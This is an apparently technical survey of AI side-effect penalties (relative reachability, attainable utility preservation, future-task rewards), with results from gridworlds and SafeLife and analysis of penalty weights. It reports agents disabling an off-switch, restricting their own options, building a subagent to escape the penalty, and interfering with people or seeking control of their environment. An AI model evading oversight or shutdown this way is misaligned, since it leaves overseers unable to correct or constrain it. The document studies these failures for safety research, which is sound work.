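At γ_r = 1, relative reachability penalizes only changes that lower the chance of ever reaching some state. When γ_r is below 1, it also penalizes changes that make a state take longer to reach. If the agent moves a tool so that fetching it takes ten steps instead of two, the tool's reachability falls from 0.81 to 0.35 when γ_r = 0.9, but stays at 1 when γ_r = 1.

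In the Vase environment, the inaction baseline contains a broken vase after the rescue. The agent could still reach a state with a broken vase, but it would have to put the vase back and wait. Discounted reachability counts this delay as a loss, so even a penalty only on losses gives the agent a reason to let the vase break. With γ_r = 1, there is no loss and nothing to offset. Discounted reachability depends on the time needed to reach a state but not on the rewards along the way, so a state one step away is equally reachable whether or not that step carries a large negative reward.

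AUP as Turner and colleagues define it has no separate γ_r. The MDP's discount rate also applies to the auxiliary values, so it determines how large the penalty for ordinary movement is relative to the penalty for permanent damage. Suppose the only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step the agent spends on a certain square, n steps away. Its optimal value is γ^n/(1 − γ). Moving one step away multiplies that value by γ, so the penalty divided by Scale is 1 − γ. An action that puts the square permanently out of reach has a scaled penalty of 1 at any discount rate.

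At γ = 0.9, ten steps in the wrong direction therefore incur as large a penalty as losing the square forever, while at γ = 0.996 it takes 250 steps. This fits Turner and colleagues' observation that low values of γ produced a substantial penalty for simply moving about. In the environment where the agent has to push a crate out of its way, performance was best at about γ = 0.996. It fell as γ approached 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

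### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in Sushi, Vase and a third environment, Box, using Q-learning, a standard method. In Box, taking the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays for good. Taking a slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can move it again. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000, and the researchers used a perfect model of the environment to determine the outcomes of doing nothing. For each penalty and environment, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on average by the designer's true preferences, which the agent did not see. The scores are averages over 20 runs.

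| Baseline | Sushi: no interference | Vase: no offsetting | Box: no box in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | fails | passes | passes |
| Inaction | passes | passes only with undiscounted relative reachability that counts losses alone | passes |
| Stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes |

The table covers relative reachability and AUP. When AUP penalized only losses, it avoided offsetting under the inaction baseline in some runs, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning. The unreachability measure failed in Box with every baseline. Even the safe push leaves the agent on the other side of the box, unable to restore the original arrangement, so the penalty is 1 for both routes. Unreachability passed in Sushi with the starting-state baseline only because the starting state is always out of reach there, so the penalty is 1 whatever the agent does.

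Only Box shows a penalty making an agent safer. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, an agent with no penalty scored 0 in Box, 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. Sushi and Vase mainly test whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour.

Turner and colleagues used five environments. In Options the agent must not push a crate into a corner, and in Damage it must not bump into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction it must not disable an off-switch, even though leaving the switch alone means it will be shut down before it reaches its goal. Offset is a version of the vase on the belt. In Interference the agent must not block a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, or for rescuing the vase in Offset, and lost 2 for the side effect in a score hidden from it.

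The auxiliary set contained 30 reward functions, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The defaults were γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67, except for relative reachability, which used λ = 0.2. "Model-free AUP" learned entirely by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and used the one-step penalty. The other agents, except for an ordinary Q-learner with no penalty, planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and used rollouts.

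| Agent | Baseline; what it penalises | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | stepwise; any change | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | stepwise, no rollouts; any change | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Decrease AUP | stepwise; losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Inaction AUP | inaction; any change | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
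| Starting state AUP | starting state; any change | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | inaction; losses | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | none | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

In the table, relative reachability uses the inaction baseline because Turner and colleagues compared against its first version. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and an absolute-value penalty, and the later version by Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline. The table is therefore stronger evidence for the choice of baseline and deviation measure than for preferring attainable utility to reachability.

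Model-free AUP fails in Correction because it compares outcomes only one step ahead. The agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it does nothing on the first step, the best policy for an auxiliary goal would disable the switch on the second, so the one-step comparison never includes shutdown. For an auxiliary function that gives 1 for each step the agent is on, Turner and colleagues put the penalty at 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown itself would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250. But by their definition of that function, the penalty is 0, because the agent is still on during the step it waits and so loses nothing.

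The two papers disagree about whether a penalty with the starting-state baseline stops an agent from disabling its off-switch. In Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch environment, agents left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline. Turner and colleagues found that agents using starting-state AUP did so only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. The difference is probably due to the weights, since Krakovna and colleagues searched values up to 300. The papers agree about the effect of penalising only losses rather than any change. With the inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP disabled the switch if the penalty covered only losses and left it alone if it covered any change. Krakovna and colleagues add that this did not hold in another environment, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

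Most surprisingly, five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent the side effect in Options, although none of them described crates or people. If optimal values under different reward functions were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous sample to find a function that resembled "have no side effects". Turner and colleagues concluded that the values are correlated, but had no proof that this holds in larger environments. For example, a crate in the corner makes many states unreachable at once, which lowers the optimal value of most functions.

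Scale also made the weight λ easier to interpret across environments. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which brings all auxiliary values to zero. The penalty then equals Scale, and the reward for the goal is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes its task.

### Convergence of Q-learning

When an agent learns its penalty and its task at the same time, R_AUP changes during learning because it depends on auxiliary values that are still changing. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a finite MDP with γ below 1 and a finite auxiliary set, the learned values for R_AUP still converge with probability 1 to the correct ones under certain conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every state while its policy becomes greedy in the limit, and its learning rates must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Scale must be positive and must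 also converge.

The proof first uses the fact that ordinary Q-learning converges for each auxiliary function. The penalty adds up |𝓡| differences of two values each, where |𝓡| is the number of auxiliary functions, so it is within ε of its limit once every auxiliary value is within ε/(2|𝓡|) of its own. Since Scale stays away from zero, the ratio of penalty to Scale then converges, and so does R_AUP. Finally, if R_AUP is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its limit, discounting keeps the resulting error in the agent's values to at most ε/2, and further learning removes the remaining error.

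The theorem covers the one-step penalty, the version that fails in Correction, and does not establish whether the policy is safe. The agent that passed all five tests took its auxiliary values from that learning process but planned with a perfect model.

### An agent that restricts itself

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) describes a robot that has a reason to limit its own later choices, which an agent that maximises one fixed reward function should not have. The robot earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button eight steps away. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button seven steps from the start. The direct route to blue passes within three steps of red and ends seven steps from it. A detour of 46 steps goes as far as 30 steps from red.

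Suppose γ is 0.9, the reward and the penalty weight are both 1, and penalties are summed without discounting. Under the stepwise baseline, each step of the direct route changes how soon the robot could reach red. Approaching red adds a total of 0.9³ − 0.9⁷ = 0.25 to the penalty, and moving away adds the same amount. The discounted reward is 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so the direct route's total is −0.07. The detour's total is −0.86. Both are negative, so the robot does best to stay where it is.

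Now suppose the robot can instantly disable its ability to move south, towards the red button, for 14 turns. The fastest way to red is then to wait on the square above it and step down on turn 15. This delay incurs a single penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.27. The robot can then take the direct route, which requires no southward moves, without further penalty, because the restriction, not its position, determines when it could reach red. The total is 0.43 − 0.27 = 0.16, so the robot disables southward movement and takes the direct route.

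The inaction baseline makes the incentive stronger. The comparison robot never leaves the start, so the penalty at each step is |0.9^d − 0.9⁷|, where d is the robot's distance from red in steps. On the direct route these penalties add up to 0.94. If the robot could arrange to always be exactly seven turns from red, it would incur no penalty and keep the full 0.43. The starting-state baseline gives the same result here because nothing else in the room moves.

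The inconsistency arises because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do, and so on which actions it has. One reply was that the example needs a free action from outside the MDP. If disabling itself is one of the robot's ordinary actions, the lock becomes part of the state and the robot maximises an ordinary reward function. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) accepts that this makes the agent formally consistent, but notes that the agent would still put itself in a state where some actions are unavailable. The numbers above support this, since the robot disables itself even when it is penalised for the loss of ability.

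Another commenter agreed that the example shows a key problem but thought the behaviour might sometimes be welcome. An agent that has to become more capable to do its task might do so narrowly to avoid the penalty for a general gain in power.

### The subagent

An agent that restricts itself may have trouble doing its remaining work. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong showed that the agent can instead build a second machine to do the work. The penalty depends on what the agent could achieve, and the second machine's abilities affect it only as far as they help or hinder the agent.

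In his example, the agent is again rewarded for pressing a blue button, and a red button defines the auxiliary goal. The agent starts eight steps from red. Under the inaction baseline, with a heavy penalty on any gain, it must stay at least that far away. The only permitted route to blue takes 28 steps, for a discounted reward of 0.05 at γ = 0.9. The parts of a robot that could go straight to blue in nine steps lie beside the agent. If assembling the robot takes five turns, the discounted reward is 0.9¹⁴ = 0.23.

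On its way, the subagent passes directly above the red button and could press it in one move, which would be worth 0.9. But the agent is still at its starting point, eight steps from the button, so its own attainable value is still 0.9⁸ = 0.43, the same as in the baseline, and the penalty is zero.

The trick works only if the agent gives up control. If the subagent obeyed a shout of "go south", the agent's best policy for the auxiliary goal would be to shout, and its attainable value would rise to 0.9. The subagent also can't do everything, because if the red button lay on the direct path, the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting for the subagent to cross it, and the penalty would include that change. AUP is supposed to stop an agent from gaining certain abilities, but with a subagent it only stops the pair from using them.

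The stepwise baseline is weaker still. The agent can program the subagent to stand idle for two turns and then do anything. During those two turns the agent could reach the red button as fast as before, so building the subagent incurs no penalty. The agent then does nothing for the rest of the episode. Its action matches the baseline action, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. Inaction rollouts reduce this problem because they simulate the subagent's later behaviour. The subagent then faces roughly the same restrictions as under the inaction baseline from the moment it is created.

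Under the inaction baseline, a penalty on losses is harder to undermine with a subagent than a penalty on gains. Suppose the agent starts 15 steps from the red button and has to give its own legs to the subagent. It can then no longer walk to the button, its attainable value falls from 0.21 to 0, and it incurs a penalty unless the subagent still obeys it. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine AUP, which was meant to limit power, more than relative reachability, which was meant to preserve options. This is a problem for the designer because the penalty on gains is the part that kept agents from disabling the off-switch.

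One commenter replied that a suitable auxiliary goal would result in a penalty for creating a subagent. An example is a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the subagent exists. If the agent builds nothing and waits, the world stays in that state, but if it builds the subagent, the world soon leaves it. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answered that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he thought impossible. The commenter responded that one only has to identify the starting state. Armstrong also argued that the penalty for building the subagent has to exceed the penalty for doing the task without it, which is a harder objection to answer. Almost any useful action has some impact, so the subagent can be worth building even if it doesn't bring the penalty to zero.

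Two other commenters discussed whether the formula itself could be repaired, but neither worked out the details. One blamed the baseline term Q*_i(s, ∅), which counts anything the subagent does while the agent waits as part of the background, just as it does a person's actions. He expected that without this term, the agent would stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The other replied that the change would stop people from actually pursuing those goals if the world state is fully observable, but that it seemed "a pretty decent idea" under partial observability.

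## Choosing the penalty weight by search, 2019 to 2020

The gridworld results depended on a good choice of the penalty weight λ. Krakovna and colleagues chose theirs by scoring agents on the designer's true preferences, but a designer who could do that outside a test would not need a penalty. Turner and colleagues wrote that λ loosely expresses how strongly the designer suspects that the written reward is wrong, but this does not give a specific value for λ. In 2022, Turner and others derived a weight, p/(1 − p), from the chance of correction. Before then, designers had to search for a weight and risked trying a harmful one along the way.

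### Hard limits and exchange rates

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) compares two rules for an agent that knows the utility u and the impact I of every plan open to it. Under a hard limit, the agent picks the plan with the highest u among those whose impact is within the limit. Under an exchange rate, it picks the plan with the highest u − λI, so it accepts up to 1/λ units of impact for each extra unit of utility. For a reinforcement learning agent, u is the discounted reward of a whole policy and I is the policy's total discounted penalty.

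TurnTrout's illustration uses hours of work as the impact and dollars as the utility. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, tending a garden pays $15 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours. With a limit of four hours, the newspaper route is best. With an exchange rate between hours and dollars, the best choice depends on the rate. At $11.25 an hour, mowing leaves a surplus of $8.75, gardening $3.75 and the newspaper route nothing. The route takes three more hours than mowing and pays only $25 more, so it is best only if an hour is worth less than $8.33. Gardening is never best under either rule because mowing pays more for the same time, and TurnTrout calls such a plan dominated.

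A commenter preferred a hard limit on impact. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which would outweigh its penalty at almost any penalty weight λ and would probably involve taking over the universe. TurnTrout replied that the utility u lies between 0 and 1. Armstrong and Levinstein had required a bounded u for the same reason, and added that the agent should be able to get close to the maximum fairly easily. With this bound, as in the 2018 proposal, a plan with an impact above 1/λ can never beat doing nothing.

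### How the best plan changes with the weight

Suppose plan b has more utility than plan a, and also more impact. Then b is better when u_b − λI_b > u_a − λI_a, which rearranges to

1/λ > (I_b − I_a) / (u_b − u_a)

Only the extra impact and the extra utility matter. Take a gardening robot whose written reward counts only the weeds it removes:

| Plan | Utility | Impact | Replaces the plan above it when 1/λ passes | Best for λ |
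|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – | above 0.5 |
| Pull weeds by hand | 0.5 | 1 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Use a hoe | 0.7 | 2 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 0.017 to 0.2 |
| Poison the soil | 1 | 20 | 18/0.3 = 60 | below 0.017 |

Each plan is best over one unbroken range, so a plan that has lost its place never returns.

TurnTrout's theorem that "deals get worse over time" explains why poisoning the soil comes so late in the search. Poisoning becomes better than doing nothing once 1/λ passes 20, but it becomes better than pulling weeds only at 38, and better than hoeing only at 60. Pulling weeds by hand already gives the robot half the utility, at 2 units of impact per unit of utility. Poisoning gives all of the utility at an average of 20, so the second half must add 38 units of impact per unit of utility.

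Under a hard limit, the robot first does something useful when the limit is 1 and poisons the soil once it reaches 20, so the margin is a factor of 20. Under an exchange rate, the margin is a factor of 30. TurnTrout favours exchange rates partly because they tend to make this margin larger.

But some good plans are not chosen at any exchange rate. Suppose the robot's only tool besides the poison is a digger, with a utility of 0.15 and an impact of 4. The poison beats doing nothing once 1/λ passes 20. The digger does so only past 26.7, when the poison is already better than both. No λ makes the robot use the digger, while any hard limit from 4 up to 20 does. TurnTrout proves more generally that every plan that is best at some exchange rate is also best at some hard limit, but not the reverse. Some constraints therefore have no matching λ, which qualifies a suggestion by Lindner and colleagues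 that a designer can treat λ as a way of communicating a constraint.

The hard limit also has a weakness if it applies to expected impact and the robot is allowed to randomise. With a limit of 4, the robot could poison the soil with probability 0.2. Its expected impact would be 4 and its expected utility 0.2, which is higher than the digger's 0.15.

### Lowering the weight step by step

Starting with a high λ and lowering it seems safe because the agent begins by doing nothing, and the designer can stop at the first satisfactory result. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that the agent would go straight from idle to dangerous. TurnTrout gives a condition under which this cannot happen, and it needs only four numbers. Let every catastrophe have an impact of at least I_cat. Let the satisfactory plans have utilities from u_lo to u_hi and impacts of at most I_sat, leaving out dominated plans. Then

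a satisfactory plan beats everything that scores below u_lo once 1/λ passes I_sat / (u_hi − u_lo)

no catastrophe is best before 1/λ reaches (I_cat − I_sat) / (1 − u_lo)

If the second value is larger, the agent reaches a satisfactory plan first, and the ratio of the two values is the safety margin. For example, if satisfactory plans have utilities from 0.4 to 0.7 and catastrophes have at least ten times their impact, the margin is a factor of 4.5. The condition uses a range of plans because neighbouring plans may differ in utility by as little as one ten-millionth, which would make a guarantee for one particular plan useless.

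For the gardening robot, with hand-weeding and hoeing as the satisfactory plans, the two values of 1/λ are 10 and 36. The true limits are 2 and 60, so the guarantee is cautious. A designer who starts from a low value of 1/λ and multiplies it by less than 3.6 each time will eventually try a setting between 10 and 36. Subtracting a fixed amount from λ is riskier, as Lindner and colleagues point out. A designer who started at λ = 1.2 and subtracted 0.6 each time would see the robot do nothing twice and then poison the soil at λ = 0.

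The margin is relative, so the designer cannot use it to choose a starting value for 1/λ. In TurnTrout's hypothetical example, a team has proved a wide margin and plans to begin with 1/λ = 1, but nothing guarantees that 1 is low enough. He proposes starting 1/λ at the impact of making one paperclip, the reference action of 2018, and increasing it by that amount.

The method also assumes that the designer can recognise a satisfactory result. Naiff and Goel object that the agent may know about some long-term effects that the people judging it don't, so those people could lower λ past the safe range without noticing. They add that the range may be unstable.

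Above all, the measure must assign catastrophes much more impact than useful plans. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction may produce mostly toxic waste, and another a larger mass of harmless waste. If the toxic reaction is at least as productive, the harmless one is a dominated plan, and the agent will not choose it under a hard limit or at any λ. They also expect problems in chaotic environments, where every ordinary movement eventually changes a great deal. The agent would do nothing at most weights, and a weight low enough to let it move might no longer prevent real damage. The problem would be worse for an agent that predicts consequences more accurately.

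### Weight sweeps in the gridworlds

Turner and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ for model-free AUP and recorded whether the agent finished its task and whether it caused the side effect. In Options, the crate environment, the agent caused the side effect when the weight was small and never reached the goal when the weight was above 1. At weights in between, including the default of 0.67, it reached the goal without causing the side effect.

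The experimenters concluded that one can "seemingly" lower the penalty weight λ until the agent becomes effective. The order of outcomes in the Options gridworld matches TurnTrout's condition. However, each gridworld had one known side effect, and the experimenters could see at once whether it had happened.

### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its number of living neighbours determines whether it lives at the next step. SafeLife adds an agent that can move, create cells and destroy them. Cells next to the agent don't come to life or die, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching it. The levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds.

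In three of the four tasks the agent earned reward for keeping grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score was 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4.

Random auxiliary rewards over whole images would have taken far too much experience to learn. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used the images it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed each image to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the values of actions under that reward. It then spent 3.9 million steps learning its task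 with the penalty, while those values stayed fixed.

During those last steps λ rose linearly from 0.001 to 0.1, whereas TurnTrout's procedure lowered it. With a large λ from the start, the agent would have avoided the penalty by doing nothing before it had learned the task. Starting low let it learn the task first and then find a less disruptive way to do it. This makes sense in a simulator, where early damage does no real harm. Turner and colleagues warn that AUP restrains only the learned policy, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

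They compared AUP with four other agents. Two had no penalty and used the standard learning methods PPO and DQN. A third used AUP with a random projection of the image in place of the autoencoder. The fourth, called Naive, was penalized for every cell that differed from its initial state. All the agents except DQN learned with PPO.

| Task | AUP's reward, compared with PPO | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | Naive, compared with AUP |
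|---|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells, easy | higher | 28% | less reward; also few side effects |
| Add grey cells, more green cells | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Add grey cells, with random spawners | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% | less reward, far fewer side effects |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but Naive reduced them more in two. Where nothing moves by itself, a penalty for changed cells almost directly measures damage to the green ones. In the task with spawners, which create yellow cells at random, the Naive agent wandered erratically. The random projection worked well only in this task, where it matched AUP's reward and caused 48% fewer side effects than PPO.

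Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the first of four related tasks and kept them for the other three, and a final weight of 0.1 was of some use across all four. In a separate sweep on the first task, they tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher values. In this sweep, the default agent earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of PPO's side effects, a smaller reduction than in the main comparison. Results also varied with the randomly generated levels. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made performance worse, which surprised them because more had been better in the gridworlds.

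The agent saw a 25-by-25-cell window centred on itself, but the paper models the problem as an ordinary MDP and lists partially observable environments among those where AUP had not yet been tested.

### Why a weight does not transfer

AUP's weights of 0.67 in the gridworlds and 0.1 in SafeLife are not comparable, because its penalty is a difference between optimal values, which grow with the discount rate and the size of the rewards. *Position* (2025), a paper on training neural networks under constraints, says that penalty weights in general have no meaning on their own and rarely carry over from one problem to another.

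With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, no optimal value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues prove in the SafeLife paper that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps for certain, their optimal values differ by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

| | Most that the values can differ at γ = 0.97 | At γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the agent can undo in two steps | 1.97 | 1.996 |
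| Irreversible change | 33.3 | 250 |

SafeLife used γ = 0.97 and the gridworlds used 0.996. At λ = 0.1, moving from the first value to the second would raise the largest possible penalty for an irreversible change from about 3.3 to 25, while the reward for reaching a goal might still be 1. The limit for the reversible change would stay at about 0.2, so no single adjustment of λ could keep both limits the same.

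Dividing the penalty by Scale, the total of the auxiliary values after doing nothing, removes the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the penalty for losing everything, but γ still affects the penalty for ordinary movement. Multiplying the auxiliary rewards by a constant leaves the scaled penalty unchanged, but adding a constant does not. If the designer adds 9 to rewards that average 0.5, the differences between values stay the same, but Scale becomes 19 times as large, so the penalty falls to a nineteenth. Turner and colleagues prove in their gridworld paper that dividing by the penalty of a mild reference action instead avoids this, because the added constant cancels in that penalty too.

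The SafeLife version leaves out Scale and only averages over the auxiliary rewards. Its single auxiliary reward came from a newly trained autoencoder, and Turner and colleagues note that the reward's size was not comparable between trials. The same λ may therefore have imposed a heavier penalty in some runs than in others.

None of these normalisations applies to the task reward, so if a designer makes the goal worth 50 instead of 1, λ must also be 50 times as large to produce the same behaviour. A hard limit avoids this problem, because multiplying u by 50 leaves the ranking of the permitted plans unchanged. *Position* recommends constraints partly because their levels are in the units of what the designer wants to control. Such units help when the requirement is, say, that half of a network's parameters be zero, but a limit of 3 on attainable utility means little until the designer has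 compared it with the impact of some familiar action.

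## The 2020 proposal to reward readiness for future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want other things done in the same place later. Earlier impact measures started from an intuition about what impact is. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it if someone later asks, but this doesn't matter if nobody will ever use the room again.

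"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" models the problem as a sequence of two tasks. The agent knows the first task but not the second, which begins in the state where the first ends. While the agent works on the first task, it earns extra reward for how well it could do the second.

### The auxiliary reward

After T steps, in state s_T, the agent receives its ordinary task reward plus

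r_aux(s_T) = β · D(s_T) · Σ_i F(i) V*_i(s_T)

Each possible future task i has one goal state. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches that state, and the task then ends. The optimal value of task i from the current state, V*_i(s_T), is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps to the goal. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Krakovna and colleagues make every state of the world an equally likely goal, so F(i) = 1/|S|. The weight β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one, much as λ sets how much a penalty counts.

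D(s_T) is 1 if the current task ends in s_T and 1 − γ otherwise. This definition treats γ as the probability that a process continues for another step, so the current task has probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. Discounting multiplies the auxiliary reward at step T by γ^T. At an ordinary step, the combined factor is γ^T(1 − γ), the probability that the task continues T times and then ends. If the agent finishes its task at step T, the task is certain to end there, so the factor is γ^T, the probability of getting that far. These factors sum to 1 over a whole run, so the discounted sum of auxiliary rewards is β times the expected value of the second task, averaged over the steps at which it might begin.

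The discount rate thus determines how soon the agent should be ready for a new task. At γ = 0.99, a task that the agent never finishes lasts 100 steps on average, and at γ = 0.95 it lasts 20. At γ = 1, a case that *Be Considerate* (2021) works through, D is 0 everywhere except at the end of the task, so the agent gets credit for keeping options open only in the state where it finishes.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching the far side of a room, where its task ends. The direct route takes one step and breaks a vase, and the detour takes two steps. Half of the possible goals need an intact vase, and every goal that is still possible has a value of 0.8. At γ = 0.9 the totals are

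direct route: 0.9 + β(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.9 + 0.44β

detour: 0.81 + 0.8β

The robot takes the detour if β is above 0.25.

The same γ discounts both the current and future tasks and sets the chance that the current task ends. A designer who wants the agent to value distant rewards must therefore also assume that new tasks rarely interrupt the current one. The 2022 model uses a separate symbol, p, for the chance that the true objective arrives. Turner and colleagues describe the 2020 proposal as approximately a special case of their theorem.

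### Which future tasks count

The older idea is to reward an agent for staying able to return to its starting state. This amounts to a future-task reward with a single goal, so it treats all irreversible damage alike. When there are many possible goals, greater damage reduces the reward more because it rules out more of them.

In the published reviews of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, one reviewer doubted that future goals would cover everything, since a robot in a museum would need a future task for every statue. A uniform distribution over states meets this objection in principle, because every state with a given statue intact is a possible goal. In practice, a museum has too many states to list, and the result depends on how the designer describes a state. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP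 podcast, Krakovna said the description should be as coarse as possible while still distinguishing whatever people care about. She also suggested giving more weight to tasks that are more likely or more important.

Another reviewer asked whether the agent would ever cook breakfast, since it might need the eggs for a cake later. The answer depends on β. Suppose making an omelette takes one step, earns a reward of 1 and uses an egg that a tenth of the possible goals need. With the values above, doing nothing forever is worth 0.8β and cooking is worth 0.9 + 0.728β, so the agent cooks only if β is below 12.5. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its task. The designer has to search for this value, but can do so using only the task reward, without knowing which side effects to look for.

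The same reviewer objected that the method needs an optimal policy for every possible goal, and that anyone who had those policies would hardly need help with reward design. However, the method is meant to help with working out which states people want, which is a different problem from knowing how to reach them. Computing so many values does take a lot of computation, which limited the experiments.

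### Why the plain version interferes

The reward as defined so far gives the agent credit for every option that remains open, even if someone else would have closed it. The agent can therefore earn more by keeping a person from eating the sushi, as with the starting-state baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues define interference by setting the task reward to zero, so that the agent earns only the auxiliary reward. An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy, so they say there is an interference incentive if some policy earns more from the initial state than the baseline policy does.

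Their example has two states, which one can read as "sushi on the belt" and "sushi eaten". Under the baseline policy the sushi is eaten after one step, and nothing can bring it back. The agent can instead keep it on the belt forever. Let the two states be equally likely goals, with γ = 0.9. While the sushi is on the belt, the first goal has value 1 and the second has value 0.9, because the agent could let the person eat at any time. Once the sushi is gone, the values are 0 and 1. The discounted totals are

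baseline policy: β(0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.545β

keeping the sushi on the belt: 0.95β

In general, the agent interferes whenever F(sushi on the belt) > (1 − γ) F(sushi eaten). At γ = 0.99, it leaves the person alone only if the task that requires the sushi to be eaten is at least a hundred times as likely as the task that requires it to be on the belt. The incentive to interfere grows as γ approaches 1, because the second task then tends to start later, long after the person would have eaten the sushi.

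A more capable agent could cause more harm than taking away someone's food. Krakovna added to the AXRP interview that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and stop people from closing off options.

### The reference agent

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary second one, the reference agent. When the real agent has taken T steps, they run the baseline policy from the initial state for T steps as well, which leads to a state s′_T. They then draw a future task and imagine both agents pursuing it optimally, one from s_T and the other from s′_T. Whichever arrives first has to wait, and the task pays only when both have reached the goal. If they need N and N′ steps, the value of the task is

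V*_i(s_T, s′_T) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

The agent therefore gets no extra reward for being better placed than it would have been by default. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the task has zero value for both agents.

In the sushi example, the reference agent is in the "sushi eaten" state from step 1 onwards, so the sushi task no longer gives any reward. The baseline policy is still worth 0.545β. An agent that keeps the sushi on the belt is rewarded only for the other goal, which it reaches one step late, and its total falls from 0.95β to 0.5β.

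Krakovna and colleagues prove that this holds in every deterministic environment: without a task reward, no policy earns more than the baseline policy. The proof compares the two policies one step and one goal at a time. Since max(N, N′) is never smaller than N′, and γ is below 1,

γ^max(N, N′) ≤ γ^N′

The factors γ^T(1 − γ), β and F(i) are nonnegative, so the inequality still holds after multiplying both sides by them and summing over all steps and goals. The left side becomes the total for an arbitrary policy. The right side becomes the total for the baseline policy, because an agent following that policy in a deterministic environment is always in the same state as the reference agent, so N equals N′.

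The proof has a gap because it applies the factor 1 − γ at every step, although D is 1 in a state where the task ends. If the agent can finish before the person eats the sushi, all the remaining weight falls on a state in which both agents can still complete the sushi tasks. This gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, even without a task reward.

The definition also doesn't cover an agent that has a task. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, pointed out that it identifies the best policy when there is no task reward but does not rank the other policies, one of which may be best once the agent has a task. Krakovna agreed and said of the definition, "I think it's not the final answer".

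### Chance events

In a stochastic environment, an agent that follows the baseline policy can end up in a different state from the reference agent by chance, so the last step of the proof fails. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

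Suppose the future task is worth 1 if the agent and the reference agent both have an intact vase, and that chance events in the real run and the reference run are independent. An agent that does nothing has an intact vase with probability 0.9, and so does the reference agent, so the task is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that blocks the person always has an intact vase, which raises the value to 0.9, a gain of 0.09. Blocking the person also lowers the value of tasks that need a broken vase, but by only 0.001 if γ = 0.9 and the agent can break the vase in one step.

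The incentive disappears if both runs share the same chance events. The reference agent then has a broken vase in exactly the cases where the person would have knocked it over, and the task is worth 0.9 whether or not the agent blocks the person. Krakovna and colleagues suggested this fix, which in a simulator means using the same random seed for both runs. They did not know how to apply it outside a simulator, because a robot in a real room cannot rerun the same events to find out what the person would have done.

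### The relation to relative reachability

In a deterministic environment, γ^max(N, N′) is the smaller of γ^N and γ^N′. It follows that

γ^N′ − γ^max(N, N′) = max(γ^N′ − γ^N, 0)

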